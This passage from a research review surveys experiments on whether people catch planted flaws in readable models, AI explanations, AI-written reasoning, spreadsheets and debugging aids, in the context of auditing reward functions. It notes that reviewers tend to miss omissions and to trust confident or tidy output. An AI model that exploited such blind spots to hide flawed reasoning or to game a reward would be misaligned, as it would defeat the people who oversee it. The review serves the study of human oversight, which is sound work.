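The experiments apply more directly to someone who approves scores one at a time while looking at a breakdown of each. If a reviewer sees a chatbot's answer next to its points on each rubric criterion, the points may draw attention away from the answer, as the weights apparently drew attention away from the apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment first, flagging unusual cases automatically, and hiding a model's internals until someone requests them. The third experiment gives some support to the first suggestion,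 although it differed from the earlier experiments in other ways. Automatic flags would be harder to provide in practice than in the fourth experiment, where the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual.

### Related experiments

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether findings from an early version of the apartment study carried over to a task closer to auditing. They asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and choose the one that would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test used New York listings, so the Los Angeles model was worse.

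Participants saw bar charts of how much each feature mattered. For ridge and lasso, two kinds of linear model, the bars came from the model's own weights. Other charts used SHAP, a method that divides a complex model's prediction among its features. A control group saw random bars.

| Source of the bars | Chose the better model, 19 numeric features | Chose the better model, eight features added |
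|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The placebo group may have reached 60.2% because people picked the model with the lower error on the screen, which was the right answer in six of the ten comparisons. Compared with that 60.2%, SHAP helped with the larger set of features, but the linear models' own weights did not. The number of features shown made no detectable difference. These results add to the doubt that people can use visible weights to recognise a worse model, but Dinu and colleagues did not test whether weights stop people from correcting a wrong prediction.

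*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* used an interactive prediction task to test whether people trust a model more when it is interpretable. Interpretability produced no robust improvement in trust, and feedback about outcomes had a larger and more reliable effect.

In a workplace, a readable model led people to object too much. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, ran a field experiment at a fashion company whose employees decide how many products to send to each store. The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half the decisions, employees received recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and for the rest,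 from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often and made better decisions with it. Interviews suggested that they invented explanations for the simple formula's surprising recommendations and then overruled them. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". According to Brown, overruling the simple formula led to more empty shelves and lower sales even where the two models performed about equally well. But the employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop the opaque model, so the models differed in more than readability.

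These employees overruled sound advice, whereas the apartment participants accepted a bad price. But some apartment participants may also have trusted the model too little. Those who saw eight weights followed it least on ordinary apartments, where it deserved more trust. One of the weights was negative, so an extra room lowered the predicted price. This correctly adjusted for the overlap between total rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, but the researchers suggest that some participants may have mistaken it for an error.

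## Data scientists looking for defects with explanation tools

Unlike the people who estimated apartment prices, data scientists often look for flaws, and some have found dangerous ones by reading a model. In the best-known cases, the flaw contradicted something they already knew. When researchers planted less obvious problems, data scientists missed most of them but stayed confident.

### Asthma and snow

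In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the most accurate model was a neural network. But a simpler program that learned readable rules had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

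Even a layperson would question that rule. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked doctors about it at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma so dangerous for people with pneumonia that they usually admit these patients at once, often to intensive care. The treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that sent them home because of this pattern would have put them in danger. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected it, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it.

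Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data with a modern readable model, called a generalized additive model. It computes a patient's risk score as

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …,

where each f is a curve that a person can inspect on a graph and redraw. Their best version also had ten terms that each combine two features. On data from 14,199 patients with 46 features, it predicted deaths slightly better than two types of model that people can't read. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too receive earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not recognised those two patterns, although it also had readable models.

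This is good evidence that reading a model can expose a flaw that accuracy tests miss, because the pattern also held in the test data. But nobody counted the flaws that readers overlooked. This flaw was a wrong sign, which is the easiest kind to see, and the readers already knew that asthma is dangerous. In 2015 they also knew what had gone wrong before. Readers had to know the model's purpose to recognize the pattern as a flaw. Caruana (2022) noted in a talk that the same model would suit health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment.

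The other famous success used LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions of models that nobody can read. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near that input. For a photograph, it shows the areas that most affected the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label any animal in snow a wolf.

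Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. The classifier got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
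| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no group took a second look without explanations, and the two mistakes alone might have led more students to notice the snow. The students never judged a sound classifier, so some may simply have become more suspicious. They also already knew that snow is not part of a wolf.

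In another of the paper's experiments, people with no expertise in machine learning corrected a flawed model. The model sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on its own test data but only 57.3% on new websites, because it relied on clues such as authors' names. Crowd workers read explanations and marked words that the model should ignore. Three rounds, about 11 minutes of work in all, made the model much more accurate on the new websites.

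### A strange jump at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists would find problems in more ordinary work. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common difficulties, then built these into an exercise in which a model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

Eleven other data scientists at the company explored the data and a model. Six had an additive model with a graph for each feature, and the other five had a model that people can't read, with SHAP charts showing how much each feature mattered. All eleven received a printed tutorial.

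| Problem | What participants could notice | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced by the average | Predicted income jumps at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One category under several names | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| The same information included twice | Education appears as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours fall into four crude groups | 3 of 11 |
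| Old data | A model of 1994 incomes may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | 20 wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

The average participant found about two and a half of the six problems. Most of the successes came from the last two rows, which an experienced data scientist could probably get right without any charts. The first four problems were defects in the data, and participants found them in only 11 of 44 chances. Even that figure is inflated, because the questions asked directly about the affected features and the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests.

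Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some noticed a sign of a defect but explained it away. One saw the jump at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. The exercise shows that trained people can see a defect and still accept it, but it can't show whether the charts helped or hurt, because nobody worked without a tool.

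### Scrambled charts and the illusion of understanding

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Each saw charts from one of the two tools. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

People who saw scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly less confident in the explanations, less willing to deploy the model or more likely to voice suspicion. Across all groups, about two-thirds leaned towards deployment. One person with scrambled charts made up a story about education, marriage and income and concluded that it "makes actual sense".

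People read the additive model's graphs more accurately than SHAP's charts and found the work less taxing. When the charts were scrambled, the additive model's users were also more sceptical of their model than SHAP's users were. This supports the view that a model built to be readable is better for auditing than an explanation added afterwards, though the two groups' underlying models also differed.

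Depending on the type of chart, only 1.9% to 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis represented, and about half did not understand it at all. The "illusion of explanatory depth" is people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Kaur and colleagues' results fit this description, but the study did not test for the illusion directly, which would have meant asking people to rate their understanding again after trying to explain the charts.

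People's confidence had some basis, since those who felt surer of their understanding were also better at reading facts off the charts, such as which feature ranked third (r = 0.49). But reading a chart correctly is easier than noticing that something in it is wrong. People with more experience in machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

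Two studies by Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people reject image classifiers with planted flaws. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal-recognition software. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heat maps of the areas that influenced each prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

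Participants firmly rejected models with scrambled weights or wrongly labelled training data, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about a model that relied on the background of the photographs. With two kinds of heat map, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound model, but with the third kind both models had a median of 3. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. Because every participant had heat maps, we can't tell from this study how much of the drop in ratings was due to them.

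The second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a comparison group. Its flawed models relied on a planted signal, such as a text tag or a striped pattern. The researchers counted a model as flawed only if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to the associated category more than 85% of the time.

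The researchers divided 200 people into two groups and warned only one of them about possible false signals. Participants saw either only the model's predictions or one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps; TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names; or a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings on the same five-point scale.

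| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had both TCAV and the warning rejected the flawed model. The medians are slightly more encouraging, because even without a warning, people with heat maps or TCAV rated the flawed model 3, a point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both at 4. But a 3 means undecided, and an undecided tester may not stop a sale. People who saw training images gave every model a median rating of 3, so those explanations apparently made them cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

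Adebayo and colleagues illustrate why an unsuspected signal is hard to find. Suppose an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by looking for a hospital's tag. A heat map can highlight the tag only if the engineer happens to examine an X-ray that has one, and TCAV can test for the tag only if the engineer thinks to name it. Even a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model uses it, because the heat maps also tended to highlight tags in models that ignored them. None of the heat maps were reliable for a blurred background, which is hard to see as a separate object, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

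A readable sum has an advantage here because every feature it uses has a visible weight or graph. People could see the effect of asthma without suspecting it first. This doesn't help them notice considerations that the model leaves out.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected signals. It proposes a way to score explanation methods on whether their explanations contain the evidence, not whether a person would notice it.

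### Getting people to check

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tests a way to change how people use explanations. The method, called "cognitive forcing", is to design a program so that people have to think before they accept its advice. For example, the program can show its answer only after the person has given theirs. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than just showing explanations did. This agrees with the apartment-price experiment in which people gave their own estimates first.

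The remedy has drawbacks. People tended to perform better with designs they liked and trusted less, so a company that chose its audit tools by popularity could pick the wrong ones. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) argues that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right, and they skip the explanation if reading it takes as much work as doing the task. The researchers varied the effort and the benefit in a task where people and a simulated AI looked for the exit of a maze, and found that explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions.

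If this account is right, a readable reward should help most with flaws that it makes easy to check. A reader who can see the weights can spot a wrong sign in a second. Finding the behaviour that scores highest may take as much work with the formula as without it, so even a conscientious reader might skip that check.

### Errors in written reasoning

Recent experiments have studied the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Of the nine experienced users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight said they read it sometimes or often. The text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but researchers can plant errors in it and see whether readers find them.

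*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 people recruited through university classes. The problems involved arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and some of the solutions contained a single planted error. The table covers the five formats that showed reasoning steps.

| Format | Preferred overall by | Located the error | Flagged a sound solution |
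|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Steps backed by a vote among several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is unlikely to be due to chance, even though each figure is based on only about 20 answers. The false-alarm rates are much less certain, since 7.7% and 19.2% probably represent two and five people out of 26. The formats also differed in length and wording, so structure may not be the only cause.

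Other studies found that extra structure made reasoning easier to understand. Users of *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) understood reasoning more accurately, and felt it took less effort, when they saw it as interactive diagrams instead of raw text. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people said they understood summaries of a model's reasoning better than the original. These results are compatible with Lim and colleagues' findings, because a summary can make an argument easier to follow while hiding the step where it fails.

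A much larger experiment suggests which errors readers miss. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, with an AI's moral judgment and reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The d′ values in the table, calculated from the published rates, measure how well people told each kind of flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

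| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

Omissions were the hardest errors to notice and also the most common in reasoning collected from six AI models. Some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. Participants who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as those who saw sound reasoning (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7), while those who noticed an error gave an average rating of 1.99.

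Confident wording also made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", and 50.4% of the time when it used words such as "perhaps". These rates appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so confident wording may have made people less willing to object without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. It had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted the AI.

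AI models that checked the same reasoning also found omissions hardest, but different instructions made a large difference.

| Instructions to the AI checker | Omissions found | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any error | 31% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Look for errors on a list of types | 79% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Look for omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

The list of error types more than doubled the number of omissions found without adding false alarms. Park and colleagues did not test whether such a list would help people as much.

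## Spreadsheets with planted errors

A spreadsheet closely resembles a readable reward. Its formulas are short, its cells are labeled, and a reader can inspect every formula that goes into the single final number. Researchers have been planting errors in spreadsheets for decades, and people who search for them typically find a little over half. Omissions are hard to notice in spreadsheets too. In one experiment, people who were given the formulas found no more errors than people who were given only the results.

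### A bid for a wall

In *Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996), 72 business students built a spreadsheet from a short description of a construction job. They had to work out two bids for a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, one using brick at $2 per cubic foot and the other using lava rock. Both bids included a 30% profit margin. A crew of two would build the wall in three eight-hour days, and each worker would earn $10 an hour, plus 20% for benefits. The table shows the calculation for brick.

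| | Formula | Correct | One worker forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3 days × 8 hours × 2 people | 48 | 24 |
| Labour | hours × $10 × 1.2 | $576 | $288 |
| Brick | 20 × 6 × 2 × $2 | $480 | $480 |
| Total cost | labour + brick | $1,056 | $768 |
| Bid | total cost × 1.3 | $1,373 | $998 |

The last column shows the most common mistake, which accounted for 11 of the students' 30 errors. A company that made it would bid less than the wall costs to build. The faulty formula, 3 days × 8 hours, looks reasonable, but to notice the mistake a reader has to remember that two people are working, just as someone reading a vacuum cleaner's reward has to think of noise.

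Only 1.7% of the cells were wrong, but 38% of the spreadsheets were, because nearly every cell affects the final number. If each of N cells has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

P = 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

With 25 cells and an error rate of 1.7% per cell, P, the chance of at least one error, is 35%, close to the actual result. With 100 cells, it is 82%. A long rubric could accumulate mistakes in the same way, though a mistake in one criterion would not necessarily change which behaviour scores best.

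Panko then taught most of the students how to check a spreadsheet and asked them to debug their own, without telling them whether it contained an error. Of the 19 who had a faulty spreadsheet, three corrected it and 12 changed nothing. The other four made changes but still had the wrong answer. Nobody with a correct spreadsheet changed it.

Panko suspected that the thinking that leads to an error also makes the error hard to see afterwards. Students also tended to put several steps in one cell, which made their formulas hard to read. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody else checked the same spreadsheets.

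### Checking with and without formulas

*Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) is the experiment closest to a fair test of readability. In it, 113 MBA students looked for eight errors planted in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups had the spreadsheet on paper or on a screen, with or without its formulas. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

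The students found only about half of the errors. Those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the final numbers, and the special printout didn't help either. Students who worked on paper found more errors than those who worked on screens, but took longer.

The special printout appeared to reduce false alarms. If its readers still found as many errors, they were better at telling errors from correct entries. That would be a benefit of readable formulas, but the result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

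*An Empirical Study of Spreadsheet Error-Finding Performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) tested whether expertise helps people find errors. Thirty accountants and 30 MBA students searched six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. They found about 55% of the errors, although the researchers considered the errors simple and conspicuous. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) reports that the accountants found slightly more errors than the students, and that people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster than people with less but did not find more errors.

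Later results were similar. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Detection rates varied widely between errors. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest, and fewer than 60% found the easiest. Panko adds that people are especially likely to miss omissions, particularly those that come from misunderstanding the situation. Mechergui and Sreedharan study the same kind of flaw in rewards.

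### Confidence and group inspection

People who make errors in spreadsheets are usually confident that they haven't. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008), 80 students built a two-year income statement, alone or in groups of three, and estimated the chance that it contained an error.

| | Average estimate | Spreadsheets with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 18% | 86% |
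| Groups of three | 13% | 27% |

Panko later told one class how few of the people who worked alone had succeeded. He then asked those in the class who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they had succeeded, and well over half did.

Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they catch and never learn how many they missed. Finding a few errors can therefore make them feel thorough. In a second experiment, students estimated a 49% chance of an error before they built their spreadsheets and a 38% chance afterwards.

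A tidy layout may also raise confidence. Panko describes a 1996 study in which Reithel, Nichols and Robinson showed people short and long spreadsheets, some well formatted and some poorly formatted. People were much more confident in the long, well-formatted one than in the others, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors. A long rubric with neat headings might reassure its readers in the same way.

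Panko's second experiment also tested whether a warning improves accuracy. He told 28 of 55 students what share of earlier students had made errors in the same two tasks. Seven of these 28 built both spreadsheets correctly, compared with two of the 27 who received no warning. The reported p-value of 0.04 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.08, so this is only weak evidence that a warning helps. Another limitation is that the students were building spreadsheets, not checking someone else's.

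Adding inspectors had a clearer effect. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students each searched a spreadsheet for eight planted errors, then met in groups of three to inspect it again. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. The gain was greatest for the errors individuals had the most trouble finding.

The discussions uncovered no new errors, and one group dropped an error that a member had already found. If each member had an independent 63% chance of catching each error, the combined lists would contain 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). The groups found only 83%, which suggests that members tended to miss the same errors. Several people who audit a reward separately could therefore expect to find more flaws together than any one of them would alone, but they may all overlook the same difficult one. Combining their lists would also combine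 their false alarms, unless they discuss which reports to keep.

### Arrows between cells

Some displays do help people find errors. A spreadsheet program normally shows a formula only when the user selects its cell, so a reader has to trace a calculation from cell to cell and remember each step. *Spreadsheet Visualization Effects on Error Correction* (Chan, 2004) tested a tool that draws an arrow from every cell a formula uses to the formula itself. In the wall spreadsheet, for example, an arrow should run from the number of workers to the total hours. If the formula leaves out the number of workers, that arrow is missing.

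Ninety-six computing students corrected errors in four small spreadsheets, including the wall bid. Each spreadsheet appeared four times, each time with a different error:

- a missing number in a formula;
- a wrong number;
- a missing reference to another cell;
- a reference to the wrong cell.

One group had no aid, one had arrows, and one had arrows and colours. The colours marked each cell as an input, an intermediate step, a final result or a cell with no connections.

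The group with arrows corrected significantly more errors than the group with no aid, and did better on all four kinds of error. The group with both aids did not differ significantly from either of the others. It did best on wrong references but worst on missing references, even though an input that no formula uses would have stood out in bright pink. Chan concludes that adding more visual aids does not necessarily help.

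The arrows show connections that are otherwise spread over many formulas. A similar diagram of a reward could reveal that a measured quantity, such as bumps, never affects the score, though it could not reveal a consideration that nobody measured. Chan's study doesn't show whether arrows cause false alarms, because every spreadsheet contained an error.

### Names that read well

Spreadsheet users can name a cell or group of cells, so that a formula like "E80 = A40 − D69" becomes "netProfit = grossProfit − expenditure". Microsoft and many spreadsheet experts recommend such names because they make formulas easier to understand. *Can Named Ranges Improve the Debugging Performance of Novice Spreadsheet Users?* (McKeever, McDaid and Bishop, 2009) found that novices corrected fewer errors if their spreadsheets used names.

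In their study, 21 computing students debugged a spreadsheet that used names throughout its formulas and had 42 planted errors, 26 of them in formulas. The researchers compared the results with those of 34 accounting and finance students who had debugged the same spreadsheet without names in an earlier study. The students with names corrected 44% of the formula errors, and those without corrected 63%. The two groups did almost equally well on the other errors, which suggests that they were similar in ability.

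One of the faulty formulas was

`=EnglebertPayRate*DanielsRegularHours`.

One planted error multiplies one employee's pay rate by another employee's hours. Only 14% of the students whose formulas used names corrected it, compared with 65% of those whose formulas used cell references, even though names should make this mistake obvious. McKeever and colleagues suggest that the students with names saw that the first name in the formula was right and read no further.

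The names did help with one error, where someone had typed a number in place of a formula. The number probably stood out because the cells around it contained names. But names can also hide an error. The formula `=SUM(FixedYearEst)` looks correct even when "FixedYearEst" refers to the wrong cells. A name shows what the author meant to include, but the reader still has to check which cells the formula uses. Similarly, someone reading a reward function has to check what a variable called `dust_collected` actually measures.

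The spreadsheet had 152 names, some of them very long, so the researchers repeated the test with only 12 in *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Debugging Performance?* (McKeever and McDaid, 2010). They randomly assigned computing students to a spreadsheet with or without names. Students whose spreadsheet had names corrected 59% of all errors, and the others corrected 66%. The table gives the results for four kinds of formula error.

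| Planted error | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| A name refers to the wrong cells | 48% | 53% |
| A formula uses the wrong name | 46% | 50% |
| A different error in a formula that contains a name | 57% | 77% |
| An error in a formula without names | 71% | 83% |

The last row is the most surprising, because its formulas were the same for both groups. McKeever and McDaid suggest that names add to what readers have to remember, or make them too confident in the whole spreadsheet. They did not measure confidence, so the second explanation is untested. Only the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant, and the tests were one-sided and used small groups.

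Names also caused trouble for people writing formulas. In *Effect of Range Naming Conventions on Reliability and Development Time* (McKeever and McDaid, 2011), 32 students each wrote six simple sums with names and six with cell references. They made mistakes in 22 of the 192 sums with names and 10 of the 192 with references, and the sums with names took longer. They made no mistakes with names when every name began with a different word. Most of the mistakes with names involved ones that were easy to confuse, such as "TopshopGross" and "TopshopNet", or ones that followed no pattern.

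All three studies tested novices or intermediate users, so professionals who work with names every day may still benefit from them. But the results suggest that clearer wording may not make a reward easier to check. Structured English did not help people check robot specifications either.

### Faults that a tool does not flag

Other aids point directly to suspicious cells, much as some programming tools rank suspicious lines of code. In *Spreadsheet Debugging*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues tested whether people with such an aid stop looking elsewhere. They recruited 59 people online to search for nine faults in a spreadsheet with 50 formulas. The spreadsheet came from the energy company Enron and already contained one of the faults, and the researchers planted the other eight.

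The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group had no aid, and the other two had SmellChecker, a tool that uses machine learning to highlight formulas that are likely to be wrong. They set up the experiment so that the tool highlighted four of the nine faults and no correct formulas.

Both groups with the tool had a manual that mentioned the tool might miss faults. One group also received two warnings. Before starting, its participants had to tick a box confirming they would not rely solely on the tool. When they clicked "Finish", they saw a reminder that the tool might have missed some faults, with an option to continue.

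| Average per participant | No tool | Tool | Tool and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of nine | 5.60 | 4.05 | 6.26 |
| Sound formulas marked as faulty | 2.40 | 0.05 | 3.15 |
| Minutes spent | 11.3 | 6.4 | 10.9 |

People who had the tool but no warnings found significantly fewer faults than people without it. Almost all of them reported the four highlighted faults and no others. The 20 people in this group had 100 chances in total to find a fault that the tool had missed, and they succeeded at most nine times. Yet they were very confident that the tool had helped them find every fault.

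The warnings removed this effect. 57% of the warned participants went back to the spreadsheet after the final message. They were less confident that they had found everything, and they found significantly more faults than the unwarned group. The sentence in the manual had apparently made no difference, so the timing and prominence of a warning seem to matter.

However, the warned group did not do significantly better than people with no tool. It also raised more false alarms than either other group. Inexperience may partly explain this, because among people who had used spreadsheets for more than a year, the warned group raised about as many false alarms as the group without the tool. The warnings made people search more, but there is no clear evidence they made people better at recognising faults.

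A rough calculation from the averages gives a d′ of about 2.9 for the unwarned group and 1.9 for each of the other two. The unwarned group looks best because the tool never highlighted a sound formula, so people who copied its answers raised almost no false alarms. But they missed more than half of the faults.

Mukhtar and colleagues deliberately chose faults that the tool would miss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tool would be useful in ordinary work. A tool that caught nearly every fault would do less harm to people who relied on it, but some faults are difficult for any automatic checker to catch. As Panko points out, if someone forgets to include one of a company's ten main costs, the spreadsheet has no faulty formula for a program to flag. Similarly, a tool that highlights suspicious terms in a reward couldn't highlight a missing term, and it might discourage people from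 looking for one.

### Explaining why a cell is suspicious

In 2023, the same researchers tested whether explanations help people understand a flagged fault (Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues, *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users*). 120 people saw a spreadsheet in which SmellChecker had highlighted all three faults, and had to describe what was wrong with each highlighted formula. Two researchers graded the answers from 0 to 2 without knowing which explanation each person had seen.

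| Explanation | Example for one faulty total | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | Suspicion of 80.92% | 1.40 |
| Bar chart | Bars for the three measurements that most affected the score | 1.12 |
| Plain language | "There is an unusual number of references to other cells." | 1.58 |
| Written by the researchers | "The reference to cell I8 is missing in this formula." | 1.83 |

The bar charts and the plain-language explanations used the same three measurements, which the program selected with LIME. Yet people who saw the charts did worse on average than people who saw only a score, and some misread the bars. On the most complicated fault, plain language was significantly better than the chart. This is evidence that an explanation's form matters even when its content stays the same.

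The plain-language explanations were less helpful than those the researchers wrote, which is unsurprising because the researchers' explanations stated the answer. An automatic tool can't do that unless it already has the correct formula. Every fault in the experiment was flagged and there were no false alarms, so it measured how well people understood known faults. It didn't test whether a better explanation would make people more likely to notice a fault the tool had missed or to reject a mistaken warning.

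## Programmers given automated debugging aids

Programmers have tools that flag suspicious lines of code, much as the spreadsheet tool SmellChecker highlights suspicious formulas. Experimental results differ on how much these tools help. They seem most useful when the program is large and the faulty line is near the top of a short list. Suggested repairs have a stronger effect. In one experiment, nearly everyone repaired the fault when given a correct suggestion, but two-thirds submitted a faulty repair when the suggestion was subtly wrong.

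### Ranking lines by suspicion

The best-known method is spectrum-based fault localisation, which ranks a line as suspicious if it runs mainly in tests that fail. Ang, Perez and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* that the method needs only a record of which lines each test ran and which tests failed. A popular version called Tarantula gives each line the score

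suspicion = F / (F + P),

where F is the share of failing tests that run the line and P is the share of passing tests that run it.

Suppose an engineer writes the robot vacuum cleaner's reward as code and types a plus sign where the penalty for bumps needs a minus. Four tests each compare the program's score for a run with the correct score. In the table, a tick means the test executes that line.

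| Line of code | No bumps (passes) | Never started (passes) | One bump (fails) | Two bumps (fails) | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reward = 2 * dust` | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.50 |
| `if bumps > 0:` | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.50 |
| `reward += 5 * bumps` | | | ✓ | ✓ | 1.00 |
| `if minutes > 0:` | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.50 |
| `reward -= 0.1 * minutes` | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | 0.67 |

The faulty line comes first. But suppose the engineer gets the sign right and instead types 0.2 for the weight on dust. Every test fails except the one in which the machine never starts. The penalties for bumps and minutes are correct, but they score 1.00 because neither runs in the passing test. The faulty line scores only 0.50 because it runs in every test.

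### Two faults, with and without the tool

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested Tarantula with 34 graduate students, several of whom had worked in industry. The students had 30 minutes to repair each of two faults. One fault, in a version of Tetris, made square blocks move upwards when rotated, because the program had the wrong number of orientations for a square. The other was in NanoXML, a program that reads structured text files. It cut off part of a tag's name, so the program rejected the file.

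In the main experiment, 24 students used the tool for one fault and an ordinary debugger for the other.

| Average time (minutes:seconds) | With the tool | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, all | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, the ten students who repaired both faults | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. The researchers picked these ten students based on their results, which weakens the finding. However, an earlier trial with other students also found a significant benefit on Tetris.

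Parnin and Orso expected the tool to help more with the harder fault. The NanoXML fault was harder, as only 10 students repaired it and 18 repaired the one in Tetris. But the tool gave no clear benefit on NanoXML. One possible reason is that the faulty line was 83rd on the list for NanoXML and 7th for Tetris. Another is that NanoXML printed an error message that traced the steps leading to the failure, so students without the tool also had a place to start.

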